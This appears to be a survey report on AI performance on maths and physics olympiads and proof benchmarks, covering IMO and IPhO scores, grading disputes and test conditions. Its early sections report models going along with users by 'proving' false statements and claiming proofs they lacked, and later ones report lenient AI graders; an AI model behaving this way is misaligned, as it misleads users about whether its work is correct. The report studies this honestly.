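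Petrov and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that the model goes along with what the user appears to believe. They found that Qwen3-4B, a small model, nearly always tried to prove the opposite statement when asked to. This shows that the request strongly affects what the model attempts. It doesn't show that the model knew which statement was true, because a model that didn't know would behave the same way.

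Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before trying to prove it lowered its failure rate by about 34 percentage points. For Qwen3-4B, a warning about false statements combined with repeated checking of its own work reduced the rate from 55.5% to 32.1%. Asking models how confident they were helped little, and further training on good examples reduced Qwen3-4B's rate by less than five points.

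### False claims from research papers

*BrokenArXiv*, part of MathArena, applies the same idea to research mathematics. Since August 2026 it has used claims that a new paper has refuted, such as a conjecture with a new counterexample. The model has to "try to prove" the claim and can run calculations on a computer, but has no internet access. It earns 3 points for recognising that the claim is false, 2 for admitting that it has no complete proof or has changed the statement, 1 for changing the statement without admitting it, and 0 for claiming a proof. Under this scoring, a program that always answered "I can't prove this" would score 66.7%.

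None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the August edition claimed a proof. It identified the claim as false in 77 and said it couldn't prove it in the other 91, which works out at about 82%. The table shows how five other models did that autumn.

| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Always abstaining | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
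| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

Kimi and DeepSeek are open models, which anyone can download. No open model beat the abstaining program, although Kimi's August score was close enough that the difference could be chance. Gemini 4 Argon, which is not open, did worse than Kimi in all three months.

A model could do fairly well on this test by refusing to commit to an answer. To check for this, Dekoninck and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol both the false statements from September and the 53 corresponding true ones, with two attempts at each. It claimed a full proof in 70 of 106 responses to the true statements, but in only two of 106 responses to the false ones. It also rejected a true statement twice. All four errors were on the same question, where the model relied on a 1996 theorem that the new paper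 had shown to be wrong. The model's claims were a good guide to whether a statement was true, but the experiment doesn't show that its proofs were sound, because nobody checked the 70 proofs.

This is a recent change. On the March 2026 edition, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 13.8%, or 34.8% when it could criticise and revise its work. It mostly tried to repair its proofs instead of questioning the claim. Even when the instructions allowed it to answer "false", it judged 81.3% of true statements correctly but only 60.7% of false ones.

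### How much of the gap remained

By the spring of 2026, the best models did almost as well on olympiad proofs as on final answers. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on that year's AIME, which checks only final answers, and 98% on the USAMO, which requires proofs. Other models still did much worse on proofs, a gap that *Proof or Bluff?* had reported a year earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect on the AIME but scored 47% on the USAMO, where the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 51%.

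By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were also much less likely to present a failed proof as a success. That evidence comes from requests to "try to prove" research claims, which make it easier to admit failure than exam questions do. *BrokenMath* tested only models from 2025, so its failure rates are out of date for the newest models.

Astra also marked its guesses more clearly. It got 13 final answers wrong on MathArena's August research questions and presented every one of them as a guess. Readers who see that label know to look for a proof before trusting the answer, which they couldn't tell from the final answer alone.

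## How have AI scores on mathematics olympiads changed, and do they compare with students' medals?

In July 2024, the best AI score on an IMO exam was in the silver-medal range, and by July 2026 several models had scored full marks. But the exams differed in difficulty, and the models worked under different conditions from the students and from one another.

### From silver to full marks

The 2024 score was 28 points out of 42, for solving four of the six problems. According to Google DeepMind (2025), two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, achieved this score working in specialised formal languages. People translated the problems into these languages by hand. Students have nine hours to solve the problems, but the software developer Simon Willison notes that the systems took up to three days.

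In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35. Their language models read the official problem statements and wrote ordinary proofs, solving the first five problems but scoring zero on the sixth, the tiling problem in which the obvious diagonal arrangement is not the best. Willison found Google's result much more impressive than the 2024 one because a single model had worked within the time limit and nobody had translated the problems.

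Neither model was available to the public at the time, and the models that were available scored below 40% on the same exam. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a commentary that quotes many of the people involved, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in MathArena's tests, while Grok 4 scored 11.9%.

Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's project, measured progress by how long top humans take to solve a problem. He estimated about 0.1 minutes for a GSM8K problem, one minute for MATH, ten for the AIME and 100 for the IMO. In 2021 he predicted that models would reach 30% on MATH by July 2025, and thought that most other forecasters were too optimistic.

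Public models caught up within a year. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, according to MathArena. Over four attempts at each problem, GPT-5.5 lost three points out of 168. The official graders of the December 2025 Putnam gave a DeepSeek system 86%, or about 103 points out of 120, while the best student that year scored 110.

Huawei and RedNote announced that their models, Celia and dots-note-3.0, got full marks at the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks, according to an AFP report in The Standard. The journalist Richard Chen reported that RedNote's model was the lightest of the three in its family.

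Other models got full marks in tests outside the contest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a score of 42 for Claude Opus 5, well above the gold cutoff of 29. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the exam to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported a score of 42 for each.

### What "official" meant

IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions in 2025. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed Google's 35 points and said graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. OpenAI instead used three former IMO medallists, who graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score.

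But Dolinar also said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. The organisation did not know how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. The official mark therefore covered the finished proofs, and the public had to rely on the companies' accounts of how the models had produced them.

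Some of the people who marked the students' papers objected even to the word "official". *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* says that the quick readings companies sought at the closing party were nothing like real coordination, and that no formal rules governed how AI companies took part. Companies could keep bad results to themselves, whereas a student's score on each problem is published even if it is zero.

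In *IMO 2025* (2025), another grader calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" if they rest on the opinions of a couple of coordinators. The grader wants someone outside the companies to set and publish the conditions.

These objections matter less for the five solved problems than they would for partial solutions, because competent markers usually agree on a complete proof. Coordinators need to confer mainly about how many marks to give an incomplete one. Both companies also published their proofs, and a reader who commented on the coordinator's post checked three problems in both sets and expected full marks for all of them. The published proofs don't show how many failed attempts came before them.

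The gold cutoff in 2025 was exactly 35, so if a strict marker had taken one point off for a small gap, the result would have been silver. The Express Tribune reports that 67 of the 630 students reached the cutoff.

Myers had raised this problem in June 2025, in his exchange with Rute on the Lean forum. He argued that a proper comparison with students needed the same marking schemes, which the IMO does not publish. He said AI developers should therefore have asked the organisers well in advance for coordinators to mark the AI solutions after the students' scripts. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that he had emailed the organisers himself.

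OpenAI did not take part in the IMO's arrangement. In a reply preserved in Lean Zulip's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the IMO had emailed the company about two months earlier to invite it to a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody offered it an ordinary-language option. A person involved in the arrangement thought OpenAI could have joined if it had asked.

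The companies also disagreed about when to announce. OpenAI published its result on 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony. Brown said an IMO board member had asked the company to wait until the ceremony was over, and it had. Google DeepMind waited until 21 July. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the board had originally asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, complained that the students were the center of attention for less than an hour.

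The 2026 arrangements dealt with some of this. According to The Standard, companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit solutions within a set time. RedNote says that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the organisers graded the solutions. These rules make the 2026 scores easier to interpret, but organisers still can't tell from a proof how much computing went into it.

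### Would a student recognise the exam?

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, won an IMO gold medal as a student. After the 2025 announcements, he used the example of an imaginary team whose leader bends the rules to explain why AI results are hard to compare with students' medals. The leader might give the students several days for each question, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use textbooks and algebra software. The six students might work together, with hints when they got stuck, and hand in only their best solutions. If the team did badly, the leader could quietly withdraw it.

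The students would still have written the solutions themselves, but Tao thought a team that might not always reach bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold under some of these altered ones.

AI developers have done several of these things. In 2024 Google's systems had extra days and were given translated problems. Its 2025 model explored several solutions at once and could combine them, much like students working together. Google also gave it good solutions to earlier problems and general advice on how to approach the IMO. OpenAI says its model had no tools and could not look anything up.

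Both companies kept to the students' time limits, but elapsed time is a poor measure of the work done when a computer can run many copies of a model at once. A thousand copies running for four and a half hours do 4,500 hours of work, which is more than six months of nonstop work. Neither company disclosed how much computing it had used. A participant in the Lean forum's discussion gathered that OpenAI had used both of the students' sessions and Google only one.

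Companies that withdraw quietly could also distort the public record. Suppose ten companies each have a model that solves any given problem with probability 0.7. Each has only a 12% chance of full marks on all six problems, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 71%. If the companies that fall short say nothing, the public hears only about perfect scores. OpenAI did disclose in 2025 that it had scored zero on Problem 6.

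*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's points but argues that they matter mainly for comparing one model with another, since almost any high school student given more time, teammates and general hints would still score zero. This seems right, because a correct proof of a hard problem is evidence of ability even if the model had help that a student would not get. Tao's objection applies to the stronger claim that a model with 35 points is as good as a student with 35 points. Supporting that claim would require the model and the student to take similar exams.

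The comparison can also be unfair to the models. Google's general advice was little preparation compared with the years that many contestants spend on old problems. But contestants can't consult those problems and their solutions during the exam.

### Choosing the best attempt

Choosing the best of several solutions is the change on Tao's list whose effect is easiest to calculate. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each problem. With one attempt at each of the six problems, its chance of full marks is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If it makes four attempts at each and a perfect marker counts only the best, its chance of solving a given problem rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, and its chance of full marks rises to 68%.

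For the 2025 IMO, MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to each problem and judge them itself in a knockout tournament. Human graders saw only the winning solution. The model had to choose without knowing the marks, so choosing well was part of the task, as it is for a student who crosses out two bad attempts and hands in a third. Choosing a solution after the marks are known removes that part of the task.

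Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* used the second method. Cline, which makes a coding tool that works with many companies' models, ran eight of them on the 2026 IMO paper. It made several attempts with each model and kept each model's best score on each problem. Two language models graded the anonymized proofs, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives the scores on each problem, with the median student's for comparison.

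| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
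| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 | $0.23 |
| Median student | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 16 | – |

DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. It fully solved only Problems 1, 4 and 5, and got the other nine points for partial progress. One American student fully solved the same three problems but got only five points on the rest, finishing with 26 points, a silver medal and 90th place, according to the IMO's results.

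DeepSeek's partial solutions may really have been better. But Evan Chen's description of the scale suggests that IMO coordinators seldom give 3 or 4 points, and language models tend to mark generously. If the coordinators had given two fewer points in total, the model would have missed gold. The three models' scores of 30 points are therefore weak evidence that a gold medal costs 12 cents. GPT-5.6 Sol's full marks for $3.23 are more convincing, because other groups have reproduced the score.

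The prices also leave out most of the work, because each covers only the model's best run and not the other attempts or the runs that Cline needed to fix faults in its own software. Still, models with similar scores differed widely in price. Claude Fable 5 cost five times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored one point less. DeepSeek V4 Flash can also run on a fairly small set of local computers, since it uses only about 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token.

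### How much can six problems tell?

Das reported 42 points for Kimi K3, and Cline reported 35. Two tests of the same model on the same paper can easily differ by a whole problem. If a model solves each problem with probability p, independently of the others, and gets either 7 points or none, its chance of solving exactly k of the six is

C(6, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁶⁻ᵏ,

where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k problems out of six. The table gives the results for several values of p.

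| Chance of solving each problem | Full marks (42) | One problem missed (35) | 28 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11.8% | 30.3% | 58.0% |
| 0.8 | 26.2% | 39.3% | 34.5% |
| 0.9 | 53.1% | 35.4% | 11.4% |
| 0.95 | 73.5% | 23.2% | 3.3% |

A model that solves 90% of problems gets full marks, 42 points, only slightly more than half the time. If two people each tested such a model once, one would get 42 and the other 35 in 38% of cases. A single score of 42 can't distinguish this model from one that solves 95% of problems, and it would not be very surprising for a model that solves 80% to score 42.

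Luck is a less convincing explanation for Kimi K3, because Cline kept the best of several attempts. Even with two attempts per problem, a model that succeeds on nine attempts in ten would solve each problem with probability 0.99 and score 35 points only about 6% of the time. The two tests probably also differed in how the model was run or how strictly its answers were marked. Cline warns that small changes to the prompt, repeated attempts and faults at the companies that host open models can shift scores.

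Repeating the whole exam helps to estimate a model's success rate. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 write four solutions to each problem, without tools, and a panel of three language models passed all 24. If the solutions were independent, a model with an 88% chance of success on each would pass all 24 only about one time in 20. This suggests that the true rate is probably higher than 88%, at least on these six problems. However, four solutions to the same problem are not really independent, and they can't show how the model would do on a different exam.

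The panel's grades also need checking. The panel consisted of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and the first two had graded leniently on the 2026 USAMO. Anthropic reduced the risk of lenient grading by requiring all three to agree. It also had human experts grade one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and they gave each one 7 out of 7. These six marks are better evidence of quality than the panel's grades, but with so few, a model that wrote good proofs only 60% of the time would pass such a check about one time in 20.

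### How hard was the paper?

The six problems on a real IMO vary in difficulty, although treating them as equally hard simplifies the arithmetic. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates olympiad problems on his Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), where 5 is very easy by IMO standards, 30 is medium-hard, 40 is hard, and 50 is "brutal". The ratings are one expert's opinion, but people in the olympiad world respect them.

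Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses the difficulty ratings to argue that the two gold-medal scores gave little information about progress. The IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, five were rated 25 or lower and one was rated 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had been so lopsided, and only two other problems in that time had been rated 50.

| Problem | Field | MOHS | What it takes | How the two models did |
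|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight | Solved it, with much more algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Long routine work | Did the routine work |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Obvious steps | Took the usual route |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Checking cases | Took the usual route |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Obvious steps | Took the usual route |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity and abstraction | Did not find the answer |

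A model would score 35 on this paper whether it could solve problems rated up to 25 or up to 45. AI systems had already solved harder problems than the five that Google's and OpenAI's models solved. AlphaProof had solved an IMO problem rated 40 in 2024, and Google had announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. The rise from 28 to 35 points therefore can't show that language models had overtaken AlphaProof on hard problems, because this paper had no problem rated near 40.

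Epoch AI warned before the contest that some results would attract attention without showing anything new. In *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, it noted that AlphaProof had already solved four of six IMO problems and that general-purpose models could solve two of six on the USAMO.

Problem 3 shows what Epoch AI means by obvious steps. It concerns a function f that turns positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers, such that

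f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a)

for every a and b. Contestants had to find how large f(n) can be compared with n. Since the condition holds for all a and b, the natural thing to do is to try particular values. Setting both equal to n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. Trying primes shows that, unless f(n) always equals n, f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.

Suppose some odd prime r divides f(n). Then r also divides rⁿ − f(r)^f(n), which is rⁿ − 1, but this is impossible because r divides rⁿ. So f(n) is always a power of 2, and a little more work shows that it is never more than 4n. Each step takes care, but the condition suggests what to try next.

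Problem 1, the easiest for students, was more revealing. It involves a triangular grid with n points along each side, and n lines that together pass through every point. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. Contestants had to find how many of the lines can be sunny.

The solver needs to see that when n is 4 or more, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The triangle has 3n − 3 points on its edge. A line that doesn't run along a side can pass through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n, which is too few. Removing the line along the side leaves a smaller triangle with one fewer line and the same number of sunny lines. The solver can repeat this until n = 3 and settle that case by hand.

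Epoch AI found that both models needed paragraphs of algebra for the step that Evan Chen covers in one sentence, and it suspects they lack spatial intuition. The evidence is limited, since the reader who commented on the coordinator's post found OpenAI's solution to the same problem very human.

Epoch AI does give the models credit for reliability, because they could submit only one solution to each problem and wrote five long proofs without a gap. Wei adds that OpenAI's model "knew" it had no correct solution to Problem 6 and submitted none. By contrast, the public models that took the USAMO a few months earlier had almost always claimed to have solved the problems.

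The 2026 paper was a better test of the strongest models. The gold cutoff was six points lower than in 2025, and students' median scores on Problems 2, 3 and 6 were 1, 0 and 0. Even the American team, which came second, got only 85 of 126 points on those three problems. Solving them took more than following obvious steps quickly. But several models now have full marks, so the IMO can't show which of them is best. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, also warns that the contest changes too much from year to year for a comparison of scores to measure progress precisely.

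### When the test holds the model back

Test conditions can also make a model look worse than it is. Dekoninck and colleagues found that prompts, limits on tool use and failed connections to a company's servers can all lower scores substantially. Before they publish a result on MathArena, they try to reproduce the developer's reported score, and they look for the cause if they can't. Some differences remain. For example, Anthropic's own tests gave Claude Opus 4.8 a higher score on a set of research questions than MathArena did.

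A limit on response length is a common reason that a model doesn't finish a solution. In Anthropic's IMO test, Claude Opus 5 could write at most 256,000 tokens per solution. At least one attempt reached that limit, and Anthropic replaced it with a rerun on a setting that makes the model think less. If Anthropic had scored that attempt as zero, the average score would have been 40.25 instead of 42. Allowing a rerun is reasonable if the test is meant to show what a mathematician could get from the model, but not if it is meant to compare the model with students, who get no second chance when they run out of time.

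Cline had a similar problem with software. The models it tested had to submit their solutions through a special tool, and some lost points at first because of faults in how the program handled such tools. Cline fixed the faults and tested the models again so that a low score would reflect poor mathematics. The first results would have ranked the models partly by how well they coped with the faults.

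Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the widest gap between results for the same model. In MathArena's test of the 2025 IMO, it scored below 40%, even though it could choose from 32 solutions to each problem. A UCLA professor then reported that the model could solve the first five problems, enough for gold, without further training when a program guided it through repeated steps. Epoch AI noted that no one had independently verified the result.

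The professor's team had also given the model some help. Readers of its paper said the prompts suggested induction for Problem 1 and coordinate geometry for Problem 2. The team replied that its prompts were very general and that it would release a version that ran automatically. A student has to choose the method, and on Problem 1 that choice is most of the difficulty.

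## How well do models solve physics olympiad problems?

In July 2026, the same month several models got full marks at the IMO, Huawei's Celia scored 28.6 out of 30 on the theoretical exam of the International Physics Olympiad. The best initial scores on the previous year's exam were around 23. But in a 2026 test on a different collection of olympiad-level physics problems, the best model answered only a third correctly. Much of this difference seems to come from the researchers' choice of problems and models and how they marked the answers.

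### What physics adds to mathematics

An IMO problem states all the rules, but in a physics problem the solver has to decide which parts of the physical situation matter. One of the 2025 IPhO problems was about champagne. For a bubble rising in a glass of it, the solver can ignore the weight of the gas, which is only about one five-hundredth that of the liquid it displaces. The solver can't ignore drag, because without it the bubble would keep speeding up all the way to the surface.

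For a small sphere of radius a moving slowly at speed v, the drag is 6πηav, where η is the viscosity of the liquid. The upward force is (4/3)πa³ρg, where ρ is the liquid's density and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The two forces balance when

v = 2ρga²/(9η).

In a liquid 1.5 times as viscous as water, a bubble with a radius of 0.05 mm rises at about 3.6 mm per second. For a bubble ten times as wide, the formula gives 36 cm per second, but it assumes slow, smooth flow, which no longer holds at that speed. Real bubbles of that size rise more slowly, and a solver can't tell this from the algebra alone.

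Checking the units can catch some mistakes. The right-hand side of the formula is in metres per second, as a speed must be, so a solver who had written a instead of a² could find the error this way. But it would not reveal a wrong sign or a missing factor of 2.

In *PhysElite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) sorted 100 of Claude Opus 4.6's incorrect answers to olympiad-level problems by type of error. The model had misunderstood the physical situation in 31%, misapplied a law in 25%, and misread the geometry or a figure in 8%. Algebra errors accounted for 18% and arithmetic errors for only 6%, while most of the rest were incomplete. In one case, the model took "rope tension is zero" to mean that the whole system was in free fall, and so missed one of the two correct solutions.

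Long chains of sub-questions add another difficulty. A 2025 IPhO problem has three or four parts, each with three to five sub-questions. If twelve sub-questions each depended on the one before, a model with a 98% chance of getting each step right would get all twelve right only 78% of the time.

### Marks for each step

One sub-question from the 2025 exam shows how the marking works. Contestants see a graph of orbital speed against distance from the centre of a galaxy and must work out the mass M of the galaxy's central bulge. They may assume that the bulge is roughly uniform and that there is almost no mass outside it.

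Outside the bulge, gravity supplies the force that keeps a star of mass m in a circular orbit of radius r:

GMm/r² = mv²/r, so v = √(GM/r) and M = v²r/G.

Inside the bulge, speed increases in proportion to distance, so the peak of the curve marks the bulge's edge. The contestant therefore has to read a point to the right of the peak. Suppose the speed is 62 km/s at one kiloparsec (about 3,260 light years). G is 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ in matching units, so M = 62²/(4.3 × 10⁻⁶), or about 8.9 × 10⁸ times the mass of the Sun.

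The marking scheme awards tenths of a point for steps such as finding the formula for the speed, reading the graph and calculating the mass. The official value is 9 × 10⁸ solar masses, and the last 0.1 points are awarded for an answer within 25% of it. Since the formula squares the speed, a speed reading that is 12% too high is enough to reach that limit. A contestant who works in metres but forgets to convert km/s gets a mass a million times too small. Grading only the final answer would give this contestant no points, while the marking scheme deducts only the last 0.1.

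Huang (2026), *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to review the exam and found that the graph itself was wrong. To the right of the peak, the curve falls faster than 1/√r, which implies that a larger region contains less mass, since the mass within distance r is v²r/G. Contestants therefore get different masses depending on which point they read, and an accurate reading near the peak gives a value outside the 25% allowance.

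Gemini also found that two figures in the same problem were inconsistent about whether some gas was moving towards or away from the Sun, and that a formula in the official solution to another problem was wrong. Huang confirmed these errors and found no earlier public mention of them, although several groups had already tested models on the exam.

Researchers often use a language model to mark the steps in a solution, but in an early test GPT-4 was often wrong. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Olympic-Level Physics Problem Solving* (2025), it marked olympiad solutions out of ten and gave the right mark 37% of the time. It was within one point 49% of the time and within three points 87% of the time.

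*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that models clustered their marks at the high end even when they had a marking scheme, and gave high marks to answers that a human would score near zero. Marking many long answers at once may have made this worse. Without a scheme, most of the models distinguished even less between good and bad answers, although reasoning models did better.

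### Thirteen exams and thirty models

*HiPhO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison of models with students. It tested 30 models released up to August 2025 on 13 exam papers from 2024 and 2025, with 519 sub-questions in all. The exams range from the IPhO and its Asian and European counterparts (APhO and EuPhO) to F=MA, a mechanics test that is the first stage of selection for the American team. Each model attempted every problem eight times, and its score was the average.

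Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the solutions by comparing their final answers with the official ones and, for the seven papers with an official marking scheme, also by scoring the individual steps. Solutions marked both ways received the higher mark, so a correct final answer always earned full marks, even if the reasoning was wrong. Huang points out that this can inflate scores.

Yu and colleagues compared the marking with a human expert's for one set of solutions from each of two models. The table shows the marks for Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions to the 2024 IPhO.

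| Part of the exam | Human expert | Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers only | Gemini 2.5 Flash, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 1B | 4.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2A | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| 2B | 4.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 3A | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 3B | 3.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Total | 24.8 | 18.8 | 24.6 |

The model scored six points lower, a fifth of the exam, when only its answers were marked. Flash's total for the steps is very close to the expert's, but partly because its errors cancelled out. It gave 1.6 points too many on part 1B and 1.0 too few on part 3B. Its totals are probably accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank two models half a point apart. GPT-4o marked much less accurately, giving the same solutions only 18.9 points for their steps.

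A model can reach "gold" at the IPhO with a lower theory score than most gold medallists. The IPhO awards medals for theory and experiment combined, so Yu and colleagues set the gold cutoff for models at the lowest theory score of any student who won gold. That student may have made up for a weak theory paper with an excellent experiment. On the 2025 IPhO, Gemini 2.5 Pro was three points above the cutoff, yet 21 of the 37 gold medallists scored higher in theory.

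The table gives the results for the seven 2025 papers. NBPhO is the Nordic-Baltic olympiad, and PanPhO and PanMechanics are contests for schools in and around China's Pearl River Delta.

| Exam | Maximum for models | Gold cutoff | Best model | Best student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPhO | 29.4 | 19.7 | 22.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 29.2 |
| APhO | 30 | 23.3 | 27.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 30.0 |
| EuPhO | 29 | 16.5 | 14.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 27.0 |
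| NBPhO | 43.5 | 28.6 | 34.1 (o3) | 53.2 |
| PanPhO | 100 | 41.5 | 60.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 81.0 |
| PanMechanics | 100 | 52.0 | 72.1 (Grok 4) | 62.0 |
| F=MA | 25 | 15.0 | 22.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 25.0 |

The maximum score is sometimes lower for models than for students because Yu and colleagues left out experiments and drawing tasks. This matters most for the NBPhO, where students could earn up to 72 points.

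Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reached the gold cutoff in 12 of the 13 exams, GPT-5 and o3 in 11, and Grok 4 in 10. The other closed reasoning models reached it in 6 to 8. None of these models reached it at the 2025 EuPhO. When *HiPhO* appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, the range in its abstract had risen to 6 to 13 exams, so at least one model had reached the cutoff in all 13.

The best student beat the best model in 10 of the 13 exams. The exceptions were both PanMechanics papers and the 2024 PanPhO. For these contests, only the scores of Hong Kong's students were public, so a student from elsewhere may have outscored the "best student" listed.

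Optics was by far the weakest field. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 55% of the marks there and at least 79% in each of the other four fields. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were also weakest in optics. Lens and mirror questions require an accurate picture of the light rays, and wave questions require careful algebra. Even in the later results that Yu and colleagues presented at ICML, no model reached 66% in optics.

Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, reached the gold cutoff in eight exams although they can't process images, so the text of many problems must contain most of what a solver needs.

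### From gold to full marks on the IPhO theory exam

Several groups have tested models on the three theory problems from the 2025 IPhO, so it is the best exam for tracking progress. The scores in the table come from Huang's survey of earlier results, except Muse Spark's 82.6%, which is from LLM Stats' *IPhO 2025*.

| System | Points out of 30 | Marked by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4 | People |
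| Gemini 2.5 Pro, in HiPhO | 22.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Physics Supernova, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5 | People |
| Muse Spark, from Meta | 24.8 | People |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 26.3 | Gemini |
| Huang's agent, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 in each of five runs | Huang |

An agent here is a scaffold, a program that calls a model repeatedly or gives it tools. The agent in *Physics Supernova* raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about two points, and the resulting score would have ranked 14th among the 406 contestants on the theory exam. According to Huang, this was the only one of the earlier tests that used both human marking and a model released before the exam.

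Huang's agent gives the model one sub-question at a time, together with its solutions to all the earlier ones. For the second problem, about a clock that runs on changes in air pressure, the model writes four separate solutions to each sub-question. It then compares them in pairs, looks for errors and combines each pair into one solution, then combines the two results in the same way.

The first and third problems need fewer attempts, but they require accurate readings from figures, which Gemini often gets wrong when it estimates them directly from the image. When a solution relies on a reading, the agent has the model measure the figure again, usually by writing a short program that finds the positions of points in the image. The agent takes the median of three such measurements so that one large error doesn't distort the result.

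The clock problem shows why the repeated attempts were necessary. In one sub-question, moving a mass slightly to one side produces a force that pulls it further away. In 5 of 20 first attempts, the model added a minus sign to the force, which would mean that the force pulls the mass back to the middle, as a spring does. The next sub-question starts from this result. The model had the correct formula this time, but in 5 of 20 attempts it again added a minus sign when copying the formula. Huang suspects that the model saw so many spring-like forces in training that it learned to add the minus sign.

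Whenever the agent compared a solution with the right sign to one with the wrong sign, it kept the right one, so it could fail a sub-question only if every attempt at it had the wrong sign. If each attempt has an independent one in four chance of the wrong sign, a single attempt gets both sub-questions right 56% of the time. Comparing two attempts raises this to 88%, and comparing four raises it to 99%. This fits Huang's rough estimate that an agent with two attempts would get full marks on the clock problem about 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro evidently had the physics knowledge to solve the problem, and the scaffold mainly made it reliable.

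The 30 points may partly reflect training on the problems or their solutions, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, seven months after the exam. Google gives January 2025 as the model's knowledge cutoff, but Huang warns that developers can add newer material in the later stages of training.

Huang also marked fairly generously. Since the agent can only write text, it got the marks for a graph if its description would let a student draw the graph correctly. It lost no marks for skipping minor steps, or for leaving out two limiting cases worth 0.2 points that the official scheme rewards but the question doesn't ask for. A stricter marker might have taken off a few tenths, which would still leave the agent about level with the best student's score of 29.2.

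A new exam is better evidence than an old one. Qianlong (千龙网, 2026), a Beijing news site, reposted an article reporting that the model Celia scored 28.6 on the theory exam of the 2026 IPhO, well above the gold cutoff. The article reads like company publicity. According to it, Celia worked on the same problems as the students, and markers used the official criteria. It also quotes the IPhO secretariat as calling this the first time that generative AI models had successfully taken part in the theoretical competition. The article doesn't report how much computing Celia used or how many attempts it made at each problem.

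*Mastering Olympiad-Level Physics with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests models on the 320-point theory paper of the 2025 Chinese Physics Olympiad. Because the best scores are also close to the maximum here, it reports the share of points a model loses. A gain of only 8 points, from 304 to 312, halves this error rate from 5% to 2.5%, and the last few mistakes are often the hardest to remove.

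### Why some physics tests still report low scores

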